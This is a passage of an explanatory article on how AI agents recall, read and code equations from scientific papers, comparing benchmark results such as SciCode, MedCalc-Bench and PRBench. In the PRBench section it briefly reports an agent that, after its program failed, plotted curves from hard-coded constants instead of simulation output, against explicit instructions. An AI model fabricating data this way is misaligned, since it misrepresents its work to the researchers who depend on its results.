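When the values had to be read from the notes, the functions written from memory lost less than 2 percent of their correct answers, and the others lost almost 9 percent. The two proportions would have been the same if remembering an equation were independent of reading its inputs correctly, so GPT-5.5 evidently remembered mostly those calculators whose inputs are easy to find in a note. The test with correct values therefore gives a lower and more accurate estimate of what it remembered, 0.78 instead of 0.84. By the same reasoning, the true figure for GLM-4.6V is probably between 0.52 and 0.64.

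In this experiment, the repair step ran each function on eight training examples and showed GPT-5.5 the expected results, for up to four rounds. The second condition therefore supplied feedback as well as rules, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. GPT-5.5 also wrote each function only once, and each function is used for 20 tasks, so a single bad one can lower the score by up to 1.8 points.

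### What else the specification supplied

In the March study, the two conditions differed in more than the equation. Both GLM models could run Python but were not prompted to, and they ran in different harnesses. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes used Python unprompted in the baseline condition, which would explain why it beat its successor, GLM-4.7, there. This cannot be the whole explanation, because not using Python should also have hurt GLM-4.7 when it had the specification, yet it scored higher than GLM-4.6V in that condition. Perhaps seeing the specification led GLM-4.7 to run code, in which case part of its gain came from better arithmetic and not from learning the formula. Krohn-Grimberghe did not investigate further.

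The specifications were the Python code and accompanying descriptions from the benchmark's own repository. A model given working code can find the right values and run the program, or follow it by hand, without having to turn an equation into code. Supplying code is a good way to remove the need for recall, but using it is much easier than implementing an equation from a journal article. The high open-book scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these models would handle an ordinary source document.

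A specification also resolves ambiguity in the question. MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease, has several versions, including MELD 3.0. A model that can recall them all may still fail the baseline task by choosing the wrong one. The specification identifies the version used for grading, and the comparison then attributes the improvement to a failure of recall in the baseline. Listing the inputs helps the model find the right values in the note. The open-book template printed in Krohn-Grimberghe also instructs the model to write down every value with its unit before answering, which the baseline template does not.

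A third condition could separate these effects by naming the version of the equation and listing the inputs with their units, but leaving out the formula and coefficients. For the kidney equation, the prompt might ask for the 2021 version based on creatinine, age and sex. Any improvement over the baseline would then come from the clearer question, and any further improvement with the full specification would better measure the knowledge the agent lacked.

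### SciCode and its optional background

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of research programming, was designed to be run with or without the relevant equations. Its 80 problems come from scientists' own work, in fields from quantum chemistry to ecology, and are divided into 338 subproblems. The model writes one Python function for each subproblem. The scientists also wrote background texts that explain the science and give the equations. Withholding these texts tests scientific knowledge and reasoning as well as coding, while including them shifts the emphasis to coding and following instructions.

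When Tian and colleagues withheld the background, they told the models to recall the useful knowledge themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, passed 26.0 percent of the subproblems without the background and 35.4 percent with it. It solved 3 of the 65 main problems in the test set without the background and 8 with it. Since it still failed almost two thirds of the subproblems when given the background, its limited coding ability was a bigger obstacle than missing knowledge.

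By mid-2026 the strongest models had reached about 60 percent of subproblems with the background, and then stopped improving. GPT-5.6 Sol scored no higher than its predecessor on a public leaderboard. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, found that the benchmark itself was largely to blame. They audited all 65 test problems, dropped one that had no unique answer, and corrected the others. On the corrected version, published in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 98.3 percent of subproblems with the background. They tested five models in both conditions:

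| Subproblems passed | Original, with background | Corrected, with background | Corrected, without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2% | 90.2% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 62.8% |

| Main problems solved | Original, with background | Corrected, with background | Corrected, without background |
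|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 90.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.2% | 87.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.0% | 78.1% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 17.2% | 78.1% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 9.4% | 68.8% | 40.6% |

These models scored 10 to 22 points lower on subproblems and 20 to 36 points lower on main problems without the background. Most of the scores come from a single run, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

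### Why whole problems show a larger gap

The gap is larger for main problems because a model solves one only if it passes every subproblem. If a model passes each of a problem's n subproblems independently with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability pⁿ. GPT-5.5 passed 95.1 percent of subproblems with the background and 82.6 percent without it, a gap of 12.5 points. At those rates, its probability of solving a problem with three subproblems would be 0.951³ = 0.86 with the background and 0.826³ = 0.56 without it, a gap of 30 points. With six subproblems, the gap would be 42 points.

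The actual gap for GPT-5.5 was 25 points, because its failures tended to occur in the same problems. With the background, it failed 14 of the 287 subproblems, and therefore 6 of the 64 main problems. Without the background, it failed 50 subproblems, and therefore 22 main problems. One missing fact can cause several failures within a problem if later functions depend on an earlier one.

Both ways of scoring are valid. A scientist who needs a working simulation cares whether the whole program works, which is what the main-problem score measures. But a 25-point drop in that score does not mean that the model lacked the knowledge for a quarter of the work. Subproblem scores are a better guide to missing knowledge, though they also include failures with other causes.

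### Four causes of failure without the background

Hu and colleagues looked more closely at where the background made the difference for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On 31 subproblems, two or all three of these models passed only when they had it. The researchers found four recurring causes among the failures they attributed to the models.

Some subproblems required a long derivation. In one, laser light holds tiny particles in place, and the particles exert forces on each other through the light they scatter. To write the equation for the system's energy, a model has to combine the stiffness of each laser trap, the frequency shift caused by neighbouring particles, and the strength of the coupling between particles. Without the background, Claude Opus 4.8 left out the trap stiffness, GPT-5.5 left out the frequency shift, and Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled the stiffness.

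In other cases, the models used the textbook form of an equation instead of the one provided. Problem 54 gave an unusual form, and all three models replaced it with the standard one.

A third cause was a wrong specialised fact. In one subproblem, light bounces straight back from a layered material, and the models gave the change in the light's momentum as k instead of 2k. A model could also have worked out the correct value, since light that arrives with momentum k and leaves with momentum −k has changed in momentum by 2k.

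Some errors were coding mistakes. In a simulation of molecules at constant temperature, the models chose the right method but halved a time step twice, or used old forces instead of recalculating them.

Only the third cause is plainly a lack of knowledge, and the first is partly one. In problem 54, the prompt already contained the right equation, and the background helped by repeating it at the point where the model had to write the code. In the molecular simulation, the model knew the method, and the background served as a check on its work. So the difference between the two conditions measures how much the background helps, for whatever reason. Hu and colleagues do not report how many of the 31 subproblems belong to each cause, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference is due to recall.

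They take the larger losses of the two DeepSeek models as a sign that the losses come from gaps in knowledge rather than random variation. That is plausible, but it could also be that weaker models benefit more from a reminder or a worked derivation.

### Correct answers that the grader rejected

Repairing SciCode raised GPT-5.5's subproblem score by 39 points, about three times the drop from withholding the background. The audit found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the grader to reject correct solutions. These affected 58 of the 64 remaining problems. According to Hu and colleagues, an auditor needed specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics to spot 78 percent of the 192.

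The largest group of scientific defects, 77 in all, consisted of conventions that the reference answer depended on but that were missing from the task. For example, one problem requires writing a matrix as the product of two others, Q and R. Flipping the sign of the last column of Q and of the last diagonal entry of R gives the same product, so both versions are correct. The grader accepted only one, and the task didn't specify which.

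Another 33 reference answers were wrong, in one case because of a sign error in a formula. In 22 cases, the result depended on a particular sequence of random numbers. The original test for one simulation of a helium atom required it to reproduce the reference run, but the corrected test checks whether the average energy is close to the known value. Some tolerances were so narrow that ordinary rounding would make a correct program fail. Separately, each model failed 7 to 9 subproblems only because of the version of a software library, so the researchers now run every solution with two versions and accept it if either works.

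These defects also obscured differences between models. GPT-5.5 solved two more main problems than DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on the original benchmark, but eight more on the corrected one. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place on the original to sixth on the corrected version.

The corrections may have made the problems easier. Hu and colleagues say they added only what a well-posed problem needs, and they tightened eight tests that had been too lenient. In a check of four models, they traced all 164 newly passed subproblems to a documented correction. That rules out luck as the reason for the new passes, but an added sentence about a convention can still contain a hint. They did all the reviewing themselves, so an outside check would be useful.

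MedCalc-Bench had similar problems. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in at least 27 percent of the original version's 1,047 test tasks, the answer was wrong or the note did not contain enough information to calculate one. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and Python, recomputed each answer without seeing the original, and the researchers accepted a new answer only if at least four copies agreed.

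Doctors then worked through 50 tasks on which the old and new answers disagreed strongly. They agreed with the new answer 74 percent of the time and with the old one 20 percent of the time. These were the most disputed cases, so the percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. The leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower when graded against the original answers than against the new ones. Some of that gap may come from errors those models share with Gemini, but the doctors' judgments suggest that most of it is real.

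The later Verified version still contained more than 20 errors, which Krohn-Grimberghe fixed after checking the code of all 55 calculators. A misspelt variable name had removed the points for liver disease from every patient's score on an index of chronic illness. The factor for converting fentanyl patches into an equivalent dose of morphine was 0.13, but current American guidance gives 2.4. The code for the 2021 kidney equation used the women's threshold for men, which is why the earlier example gave 39.2 instead of 53.0.

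Errors like these can either shrink or enlarge the gap in a paired design. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of tasks from memory and 90 percent with a specification, and then a fifth of the reference answers turn out to be wrong:

| | Without | With | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reference answers correct | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 0.67 |
| A fifth wrong, specification correct | 48% | 72% | 24 points | 0.67 |
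| A fifth wrong, same mistakes in the specification | 48% | 90% | 42 points | 0.53 |

In the last row, the model gets credit for copying the mistake when it has the specification, and loses credit for remembering the correct formula when it does not. The March study risked this by taking its specifications from the benchmark's code. Krohn-Grimberghe graded against his corrected calculators where applicable, which avoids this problem but can mark a model wrong for faithfully following an uncorrected specification. He does not report how many tasks either problem affected.

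### Separating conventions from knowledge

Unstated conventions are especially troublesome in a paired design if the background states them. A model may know all the science but fail without the background because the task doesn't specify which units or sign to use. If it then passes with the background, the difference looks like a gap in its scientific knowledge, even though the model only lacked the convention.

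Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, noticed that SciCode's background texts often mixed relevant facts with conventions such as units, tolerances and unusual cases, so they rewrote the benchmark to separate them. A language model with access to the literature sorted the text of each subproblem into a task statement, a list of conventions and a set of relevant facts, and a person reviewed the result. The model under test always receives the task, the conventions and the opening lines of the function, so an evaluator can withhold only the facts. The rewritten set has 421 tasks.

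This is close to the third condition that the medical study lacked, although conventions can be hard to distinguish from facts. For example, the factor for fentanyl patches is a medical fact, but the choice between an older and a newer value is a convention. Moran and Whiting also resolved ambiguities by following what the tests implied. This makes the tasks consistent, but if the reference answer contains a sign error, the rewritten task may now require the wrong sign.

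The researchers wanted to know whether models can judge their own abilities, so they asked 20 models whether they could solve each SciCode task without the facts, and asked similar questions about other benchmarks. After adjusting for overall ability, they found that a difference in confidence between two models on a task barely predicted which would do better. The models mostly shared a rough sense of which tasks are hard for language models in general. An agent that opens the source document only when it feels unsure of an equation would therefore be relying on a poor measure of what it remembers.

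## Finding the right equation in a document

Even with the right document open, the agent can misread the formula, pick a similar equation nearby, or miss the place where the text defines a symbol, gives a unit or adds a correction.

### Reading the formula off the page

Most papers are PDFs. Horn and Keuper (2025), in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, note that the format is meant for printing and display, and that most files lack basic information about the document's structure. This is a particular problem for formulas, where a symbol's position affects its meaning. A small raised 3 is an exponent, but a program that copies the characters in order may turn it into an ordinary digit. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents try to reproduce published astronomy results, and in one paper the number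 of particles in a simulation came out as "1,0243". The original was probably 1,024³, or about 1.07 billion. An agent that took the comma for a misprint would use 10,243.

*DOCR-Inspector* (2025) catalogues similar errors, including lost subscripts, wrong Greek letters, missing terms and fractions flattened onto one line. Flattening can turn (a + b)/c into a + b/c, which is also a valid formula.

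To read an equation in a PDF, an agent can extract the stored characters or look at an image of the page. Horn and Keuper compared 21 tools on 100 computer-generated pages containing 2,052 formulas from Wikipedia, and GPT-5-mini rated each result from 0 to 10. Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3 Pro, which can read page images, averaged 9.76 and 9.75, while pypdf, a Python library that extracts the stored characters, averaged 7.69. An agent that extracts a paper's text with a Python library may therefore garble equations that its model could have read correctly from an image. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues likewise got better results for tables from page images than from the PDF's text (*Read the Paper, Write the Code*, 2026).

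### How benchmarks score a formula

The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) calls OmniDocBench the most widely adopted public benchmark for converting whole pages. Version 1.6 has 1,651 pages from ten types of document. It scores formulas by character detection matching (CDM). The scoring program typesets the tool's formula and the reference formula, giving every symbol its own colour so that it can locate the symbol in the image. It then pairs up identical symbols that have similar positions and come in the same order. Precision is the share of the tool's symbols that found a partner, recall is the share of the reference's symbols that did, and the score combines the two:

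F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (SeerRay Team, 2026) gives results for many systems, both on the standard pages and on a second set photographed again with glare, blur and distortion:

| System | Formula score, standard pages | Formula score, photographed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | 98.50 | 89.55 |
| OvisOCR2 | 97.53 | 90.37 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 97.45 | 90.15 |
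| GLM-OCR | 97.18 | 89.09 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.99 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.21 | – |

The first four models are small and built for reading documents. Xiaomi-OCR-0 was also trained with CDM as a reward, which may have helped it rank first on the standard pages. The two general-purpose models date from late 2025, so current agents may read formulas better than these figures suggest.

An extracted equation can have a character-level F1 score of 0.98 and still contain a serious error. When creatinine is above the threshold, the 2021 kidney equation for men reduces to 142 × (Scr/κ)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age, which has 27 characters. If a tool drops only the minus sign, the other 26 characters still match, so precision is 1, recall is 26/27, and F1 is 0.98. But code that uses the positive exponent gives the 60-year-old man from the earlier example an estimate of 180.5 instead of 53.0.

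Horn and Keuper also found formulas that got a perfect CDM score despite misplaced superscripts or subscripts. They had 30 students rate whether the meaning had survived in 250 pairs of formulas. CDM scores correlated with these ratings at only 0.34, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5-mini's judgments. They left out pairs that both methods had scored as perfect, so both correlations would probably be higher on an ordinary mix of formulas.

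Another benchmark, olmOCR-Bench, grades each formula as pass or fail. According to *olmOCR 2* (2025), the test typesets the formula with KaTeX, a program for displaying mathematics on web pages, and compares the relative positions of the symbols with those in the reference. A formula that has lost a minus sign therefore fails, as it should if someone wants to calculate with it. But the test can also reject correct transcriptions. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) examines 440 formulas from research papers on which its model had failed. In 143 cases, the output displayed the same formula as the reference and differed only in its LaTeX, the code used to typeset mathematics. Counting these as correct raises the model's score from about 85 to 89.9 percent.

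### Picking the equation and its symbols

A paper may contain a general equation, a simplified version, and an older one that its authors mention only for comparison. Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (2025), in *From Euler to AI*, had to solve this selection problem on a very large scale when they collected formulas for calculating π from 455,050 papers. They worked from the papers' LaTeX files, so they did not have to recognise formulas in PDFs. Even so, few of the expressions they extracted were what they wanted:

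| Stage | Expressions left |
|---|---|
| All mathematical expressions | 278,242,506 |
| Contains the symbol π | 121,662 |
| Calculates π, according to GPT-4o mini | 3,367 |
| Is a series or continued fraction, according to GPT-4o | 1,656 |
| Candidates for the numerical check | 660 |
| Confirmed as formulas for π | 385 |

GPT-4o translated the formulas into code. If the code failed, the pipeline returned it to the model with the error message, up to three times. Raz and colleagues then ran the code and passed the result to PSLQ, an algorithm that looks for whole-number relations between numbers. For example, if a series adds up to 0.785398…, PSLQ can find that four times the sum is π. The researchers did not rely on the values stated in the papers for this check because GPT-4o sometimes extracted them wrongly.

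Checking that a formula gives a simple expression in π is an unusually strong test, since a formula with a misread sign is unlikely to do so by accident. Most equations in science have no known answer to check against, so an agent that picks the wrong one gets no warning. The check also cannot recover a genuine formula that an earlier filter removed.

Finding the right equation is not enough if the agent misunderstands its symbols, which authors often define pages earlier. Imagine a paper on drying timber. On page 2, the authors define L as half the thickness of a board, because moisture escapes from both faces. On page 9, they give the drying time as t = L²/D, with D = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s. For a board 40 mm thick, L is 0.02 m:

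t = 0.02² / (5 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

An agent that searches for "drying time" and reads only page 9 may well take L to be the full thickness:

t = 0.04² / (5 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 3,200,000 seconds, or about 37 days

The agent has copied the formula correctly, and checking the units would not reveal the mistake, because half a thickness is also a length.

McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Correctly Interpret Equations with Errors?*, tested how well open models convert equations in typed text to a standard notation. The text came from 200 answers to one question in the Australian Physics Olympiad, an exam for 16- to 18-year-olds. A theorem prover checked whether each result was logically equivalent to the examiners' version, so rearranged equations still counted as correct. Two large models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek 671B, achieved the best result,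 88 percent, by comparing their answers and trying to agree. Thirty of the answers were blank and needed no model, so the success rate on the other 170 was 86 percent.

The researchers sorted the 24 remaining errors by hand:

| Error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equations invented for a missing attachment | 9 | The answer contained only the name of an image file |
| Undefined symbol | 6 | s instead of the required S |
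| Equation missed | 4 | One equation left out of a long answer |
| Equation added | 3 | v = 2s/u added to t = 2s/u |
| Meaning misread | 2 | A bracket that the student had left out |

In the example with the image file, both models agreed that the answer contained v = u + wt and S = ut + ½wt². These are the textbook equations for constant acceleration, with w in place of the usual a, so the models' agreement was no evidence that the text contained them.

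The missing brackets are harder to judge. A student typed 0.5S/v + w but meant 0.5S/(v + w). The examiners could tell from the next line of working and because the typed version adds a speed to a time. The models copied the typed version. This would pass a strict source test, but someone who needs a correct result would want the agent to notice and report the problem. The models in this study are old, and exam answers are messier than journal articles, so the error counts are a poor guide to how often current agents misread papers.

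Corrections can also be far from the equation they affect. Wang and colleagues studied one such case in depth, *The Poor Old Heart of the Milky Way*, a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues. It reports how widely a group of old stars is spread around the centre of the galaxy, about 2.7 kiloparsecs (kpc). Calculating this requires the distance to each star, which can be estimated from its parallax, the small shift in its apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun:

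distance in kpc = 1 / parallax in milliarcseconds

Rix and colleagues mention a correction of +0.02 milliarcseconds to the satellite's parallax measurements. For a star with a measured parallax of 0.10 milliarcseconds, the correction reduces the calculated distance from 10 to 8.3 kpc. The agents found the number 0.02 in the text but did not see that it mattered for the later calculation. They realized this only after running twelve versions of the analysis, with and without the correction, and seeing how much the result changed.

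### Measuring extraction apart from coding

Kohler and colleagues separated reading from coding in their study of 48 social-science papers to distinguish misreadings from coding mistakes. One model reads each paper and extracts a description of its methods, leaving out the results. A separate agent, which never sees the paper, gets this description, the original data and a set of empty tables, and writes code to fill in the tables. The evaluator can then change the extraction step and keep everything else the same.

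The test used ten of the papers and two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4. The normal extraction prompt asks for a structured description, with exact row and column labels and a regression formula for every column. The alternative prompt asks for ordinary prose, about as detailed as a well-written methods section, and leaves out the structure of the tables and the formulas for individual columns. The agents, the empty tables and the grader stayed the same. The grader gives a number an A if it is within 2 percent of the published value, a B if it is within 20 percent, and so on, and averages the grades for each paper.

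With the less detailed descriptions, papers scored about a third of a grade lower on average, and the regression coefficients hardly changed. Both differences were within the range that Kohler and colleagues saw when they reran the same agent. That range was wide, with between 25 and 32 percent of the coefficients compared across runs differing by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. An experiment with ten papers and this much noise could only have detected a large effect. It also varied how detailed the descriptions were, not how accurate, so it doesn't show how much damage a wrong equation would do.

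A more direct test would have experts write a correct description of each paper. The same coding agent would work once from the experts' description and once from the model's, and the difference between its scores would measure how much the model's extraction lowered its performance. This is the same paired design as before, except that the agent is given a correct extraction instead of a missing equation.

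Kohler and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 compare the paper, the description, the original code and the agent's code to try to find where each discrepancy began. It most often attributed discrepancies to the paper's failure to describe the original code fully or correctly, next most often to the coding agent, and occasionally to the extraction step. These labels are only a rough guide, because human reviewers confirmed 33 of the 49 they checked. The labels also varied by model. When Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the exercise on a subset, the share attributed to the coding agents rose from 33 to 45 percent.

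*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) separately measures whether a model understands an algorithm and whether its code works, using the same attempt. Its 100 tasks come from 36 papers on language processing published in 2024. In each task, the model receives the LaTeX description of an algorithm and must write one function. The model adds a comment for every step of its reasoning, and GPT-4o matches those steps to a reference solution. A score of 1 means all the steps, and the flow of data between them, match.

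Given only the description and the opening of the function, models averaged 0.73 for understanding, but none wrote working code for more than 8 percent of the tasks. Much of this gap came from syntax errors, which appeared in about 80 percent of the attempts, and from the models being unable to see the rest of the software that their function had to fit into. With tools for searching the paper and the code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, solved 39 percent of the tasks. The understanding score may also overstate how well models extract equations, since a comment can describe the right step while the code below it contains the wrong exponent.

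### When the document leaves something out

Some failures happen because the information is not in the document. Xiang and colleagues compared each algorithm's description with the authors' own code and listed what was missing or different. They found four kinds of missing detail:

- settings, such as the batch size (how many examples the program processes at once)
- protections against numerical problems, such as division by zero
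- common practices, such as how to split the data
- programming choices, such as when to stop training early

They then gave these details to three models. DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 22 to 47 percent, eliminating about a third of its failures. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 17 to 22 percent and o3-mini's from 18 to 22, but these gains could be chance, since each is only four or five tasks. Some of the details, especially the settings, were available elsewhere in the paper, in the works it cited or in the code, so a more thorough search might have found them.

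Other details do not appear in any published text. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 published coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both agents reproduced the numbers exactly. Without it, Claude Code exactly matched fewer than 1 percent of the results, and Codex at most 39 percent. With the model specification but not the code, the agents got the direction and statistical significance right more than 91 percent of the time.

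Alizadeh and colleagues traced the remaining errors they inspected mainly to four choices that neither the article nor its supplement mentions. For example, the survey data used 999,996 to mean that a person had not stated their household income, and an agent has to guess how the original researchers handled these people. One mismatch came from the article, where a table gives two significance stars to a result that should have only one according to the table's key.

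Wang and colleagues looked for gaps like these in thirteen astrophysics papers from *Nature*. Two models processed each paper, another step reconciled their findings, and a human expert reviewed every problem that remained. A paper failed if an agent had to make at least one choice that the paper left open to get from the public material to the published number. Eleven of the thirteen failed. One gave the number of simulations as 330 in the main text but as 1,000 and 200 in two parts of a figure. Others omitted units or the settings of the fitting software.

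This standard is strict because a single open choice is enough to fail, even if it would barely affect the result. Wang and colleagues also warn that some of the problems they list may come from text extraction or limited access to supplementary material, and that none should be taken as proof of an error in a paper. The audit is too small to show how common such gaps are in science generally, but it does show that even a paper in a leading journal can lack information that a source test needs.

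Besides the parallax correction, Wang and colleagues found two other choices that the text of the Milky Way paper did not settle: which stars to include, with three options, and whether to leave out part of the sky, with two. With the choice of whether to apply the correction, this gave 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of the analysis. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kpc, and only one was close to the published 2.7. An agent scored on matching the published number could understand every sentence, apply the correction, and still have six versions to choose from. If it chose at random, it would match one time in six.

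Counting the other five as reading failures would make the agent look worse at reading than it is and favour agents that happen to guess what the authors did. Kohler and colleagues describe a paper that did not explain how its data coded political parties. One agent assumed that 100 meant Democrats and got a C for the table, while another correctly assumed 200 and got a B. An agent that had seen the authors' code in training could fill such a gap from memory, so a test that uses an incomplete document partly measures recall.

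Whether a failure counts as a reading error should therefore depend on where the missing detail was:

| Where the detail was | Example | Reading failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere in the document | The parallax correction | Yes |
| In a cited work | An exponent taken from a standard equation in another paper | Only if the agent had access to that work |
| In conflicting versions | 330, 1,000 or 200 simulations | No, but the agent should report the conflict |
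| Nowhere in print | How to treat the income code 999,996 | No |

Evaluators can sort tasks this way before testing any agent by asking an expert to work through the document without the authors' code. They can then supply the missing details, as PaperBench's designers did with clarifications from the papers' authors, or accept every result that the document allows. For the Milky Way paper, a fair grader would accept all six versions that include the correction, and would have to check the agent's code to see whether the correction was applied.

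## Turning an equation into correct code

Even when an agent has extracted the right equation from a complete source, with every symbol, unit and condition intact, it often fails to write a program that computes the equation correctly. The agent has to decide many details that the equation leaves open, such as the order in which an array stores its values, how fine a grid to use, and when to stop repeating a calculation. It can explain the equation correctly and still get one of these details wrong or mistype a sign.

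### Thirty physics papers

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) scored understanding and coding separately. More than 20 research groups at Peking University's School of Physics contributed 30 tasks, each based on a published paper in a field such as nuclear physics, plasma physics or quantum optics. They chose papers with methods described in enough detail to follow. For each paper, one expert reproduced the results and wrote reference code, and another checked the work.

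The agent gets the paper and a list of required outputs, and has to write the code from scratch. The reference data enter its working environment only after it has finished. A second agent then grades the attempt with the experts' criteria. In March 2026, Qiu and colleagues reported results for six combinations of model and harness, each of which attempted every paper three times. OpenAI's Codex harness with the model GPT-5.3-Codex did best:

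| Dimension | What the grader looks for | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the method | The agent identifies the right formulas, algorithms and quantities | 0.05 | 78% |
| Correctness of the code | The program carries out the paper's procedure | 0.30 | 43% |
| Accuracy of the data | The numbers match the reference data | 0.60 | 21% |
| Completeness | All required files exist and have real content | 0.05 | 92% |

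The overall score is the weighted sum 0.05 × 78 + 0.30 × 43 + 0.60 × 21 + 0.05 × 92, which is 34 percent. An agent that explained every paper perfectly and handed in every file, but got all the code and data wrong, would score 10 percent. Qiu and colleagues also counted end-to-end successes, which require more than 90 percent on all four dimensions. No agent achieved one on any of the 30 tasks.

The same model scored 28.5 percent in another harness, OpenCode, so the surrounding software accounts for several points. The other four models scored between 18 and 21 percent overall. They too scored far higher on understanding the method (51 to 63 percent) than on producing accurate data (9 to 11 percent).

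The fall from 78 to 21 percent does not measure the share of understood equations that the agent then coded wrongly. A grader can give partial credit for a mostly correct explanation, but a single wrong line of code can make every number in a figure wrong. Some of the losses also come from the papers, since Qiu and colleagues note that papers often only partly specify details such as starting values and stopping rules. Agents tended to fill these gaps with the most common choice.

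### Where things stand in late 2026

Agents are now good at running other people's code. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* tests whether agents can reproduce results with the original authors' code, and its organisers have declared it solved.

Building a calculation from a paper is still hard, even for models much newer than those in PRBench. *PAPERBENCHX*, an October 2026 benchmark of 93 tasks, separately scores setting up the scientific model, running it, and producing results that support the paper's claim. GPT-6 Astra scored 73, 69 and 53 percent, respectively. Across all ten agents, 304 attempts scored at least 80 percent on both of the first two stages, but only 53 of them reproduced the full result. On a task about coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 42 percent for the results.

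In November, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) went further in *FrontierPhysics* by withholding the source paper. Their 56 tasks come from the research of 42 physicists, and the agent has to find the literature, choose a method, do the calculations and write a manuscript. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts (27 percent). Counting only the numerical tests, it passed 46 percent of attempts. The tasks differ too much from PRBench's for the scores to measure progress between March and November, but the results show that current agents still fail most physics research tasks of this size.

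Physicists also read all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts. Failures seldom came from wrong physics. The most common label, a lack of rigorous reasoning, applied to 48 percent of the 143 failed attempts. One typical form was a faulty check of the agent's own work.

### Four coding errors

In PRBench, agents most often failed by miscoding a formula that they had described correctly in their own notes. Three of the cases Qiu and colleagues describe came from very small mistakes.

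- In a task on how a material responds to a disturbance, the agent left out one factor of i, the square root of −1. Every value in the resulting array became NaN ("not a number"), the placeholder that computers use for an undefined result.
- In a task on how a strong laser pulls electrons out of atoms, the agent described the electrons' paths correctly but inverted the threshold for escape. The simulation therefore left out the main routes by which electrons escape.
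- In a task on shaping very short laser pulses, the agent omitted a step called fftshift. Standard Fourier transform routines store the zero point first and the negative half of the axis last, and fftshift swaps the halves to put zero in the middle. Without it, the centre of the pulse moved from 0 to −500 femtoseconds. The part of the time axis that the task asked about was then practically empty.

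The fourth error was larger. A task in nuclear physics required the full Skyrme–Hartree–Fock equations, in which the particles in a nucleus move in a field that depends on where all the particles are. The program has to update the particles and the field in turn until they are consistent. The agent solved a simpler equation with a fixed field. Its results for the total binding energy and the size of the nucleus were reasonably good, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts (MeV), when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV.

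An agent can also implement the right algorithm in a form that is too slow or needs too much memory. Some agents built enormous tables of mostly zeros, although they had been told to store only the nonzero entries. When such a program fails, the agent may make up the data. In a task on chains of quantum particles, the agent's plotting scripts drew decay curves from constants typed into the code instead of from the simulation, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden.

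### Why the program keeps running

When a Python program cannot carry out an instruction, it raises an exception, which stops the program and prints an error message. This happens, for example, if the code refers to a variable that does not exist or adds two arrays of incompatible sizes. The message helps an agent by showing which line to correct.

None of the four errors above would normally trigger an exception. A formula with the wrong sign is still valid arithmetic, and an inverted threshold is still a valid comparison. Numbers in ordinary code carry no units, so Python will add metres to seconds. An undefined result may not stop the program either. NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work, prints at most a warning and returns NaN, and almost any calculation that uses NaN also returns NaN.

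A calculation has converged when further repetitions no longer change the answer. It can converge to the solution of the wrong equation or to an incorrect solution of the intended one, so the nuclear physics program could have reported convergence even if its answer was wrong.

Without an error message, the agent has to notice that something is wrong. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never worked backwards from a strange result to its cause. In one task, the scripts ran to the end but produced no output. The agents in PRBench rarely compared intermediate values with known limits, tried special cases with exact solutions, or wrote small tests for parts of the program.

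### One wrong sign

A short formula is enough to show why some tests miss these errors. A ball leaves the top of a tower of height h at speed v and angle θ above the horizontal. Ignoring air resistance, it lands at a distance

R = (v cos θ / g) × (v sin θ + √(v² sin² θ + 2gh))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Suppose an agent copies the formula correctly into its notes but makes one of three errors in the last term of the code. It writes −2gh instead of +2gh, loses the factor of 2, or forgets g. The table gives the results for a speed of 20 m/s:

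| Test | Correct code | −2gh | gh | 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° from a 10 m tower: the program runs | 49.1 m | 23.2 m | 45.3 m | 41.8 m |
| 45° from the ground: should give 40.8 m | 40.8 m | 40.8 m | 40.8 m | 40.8 m |
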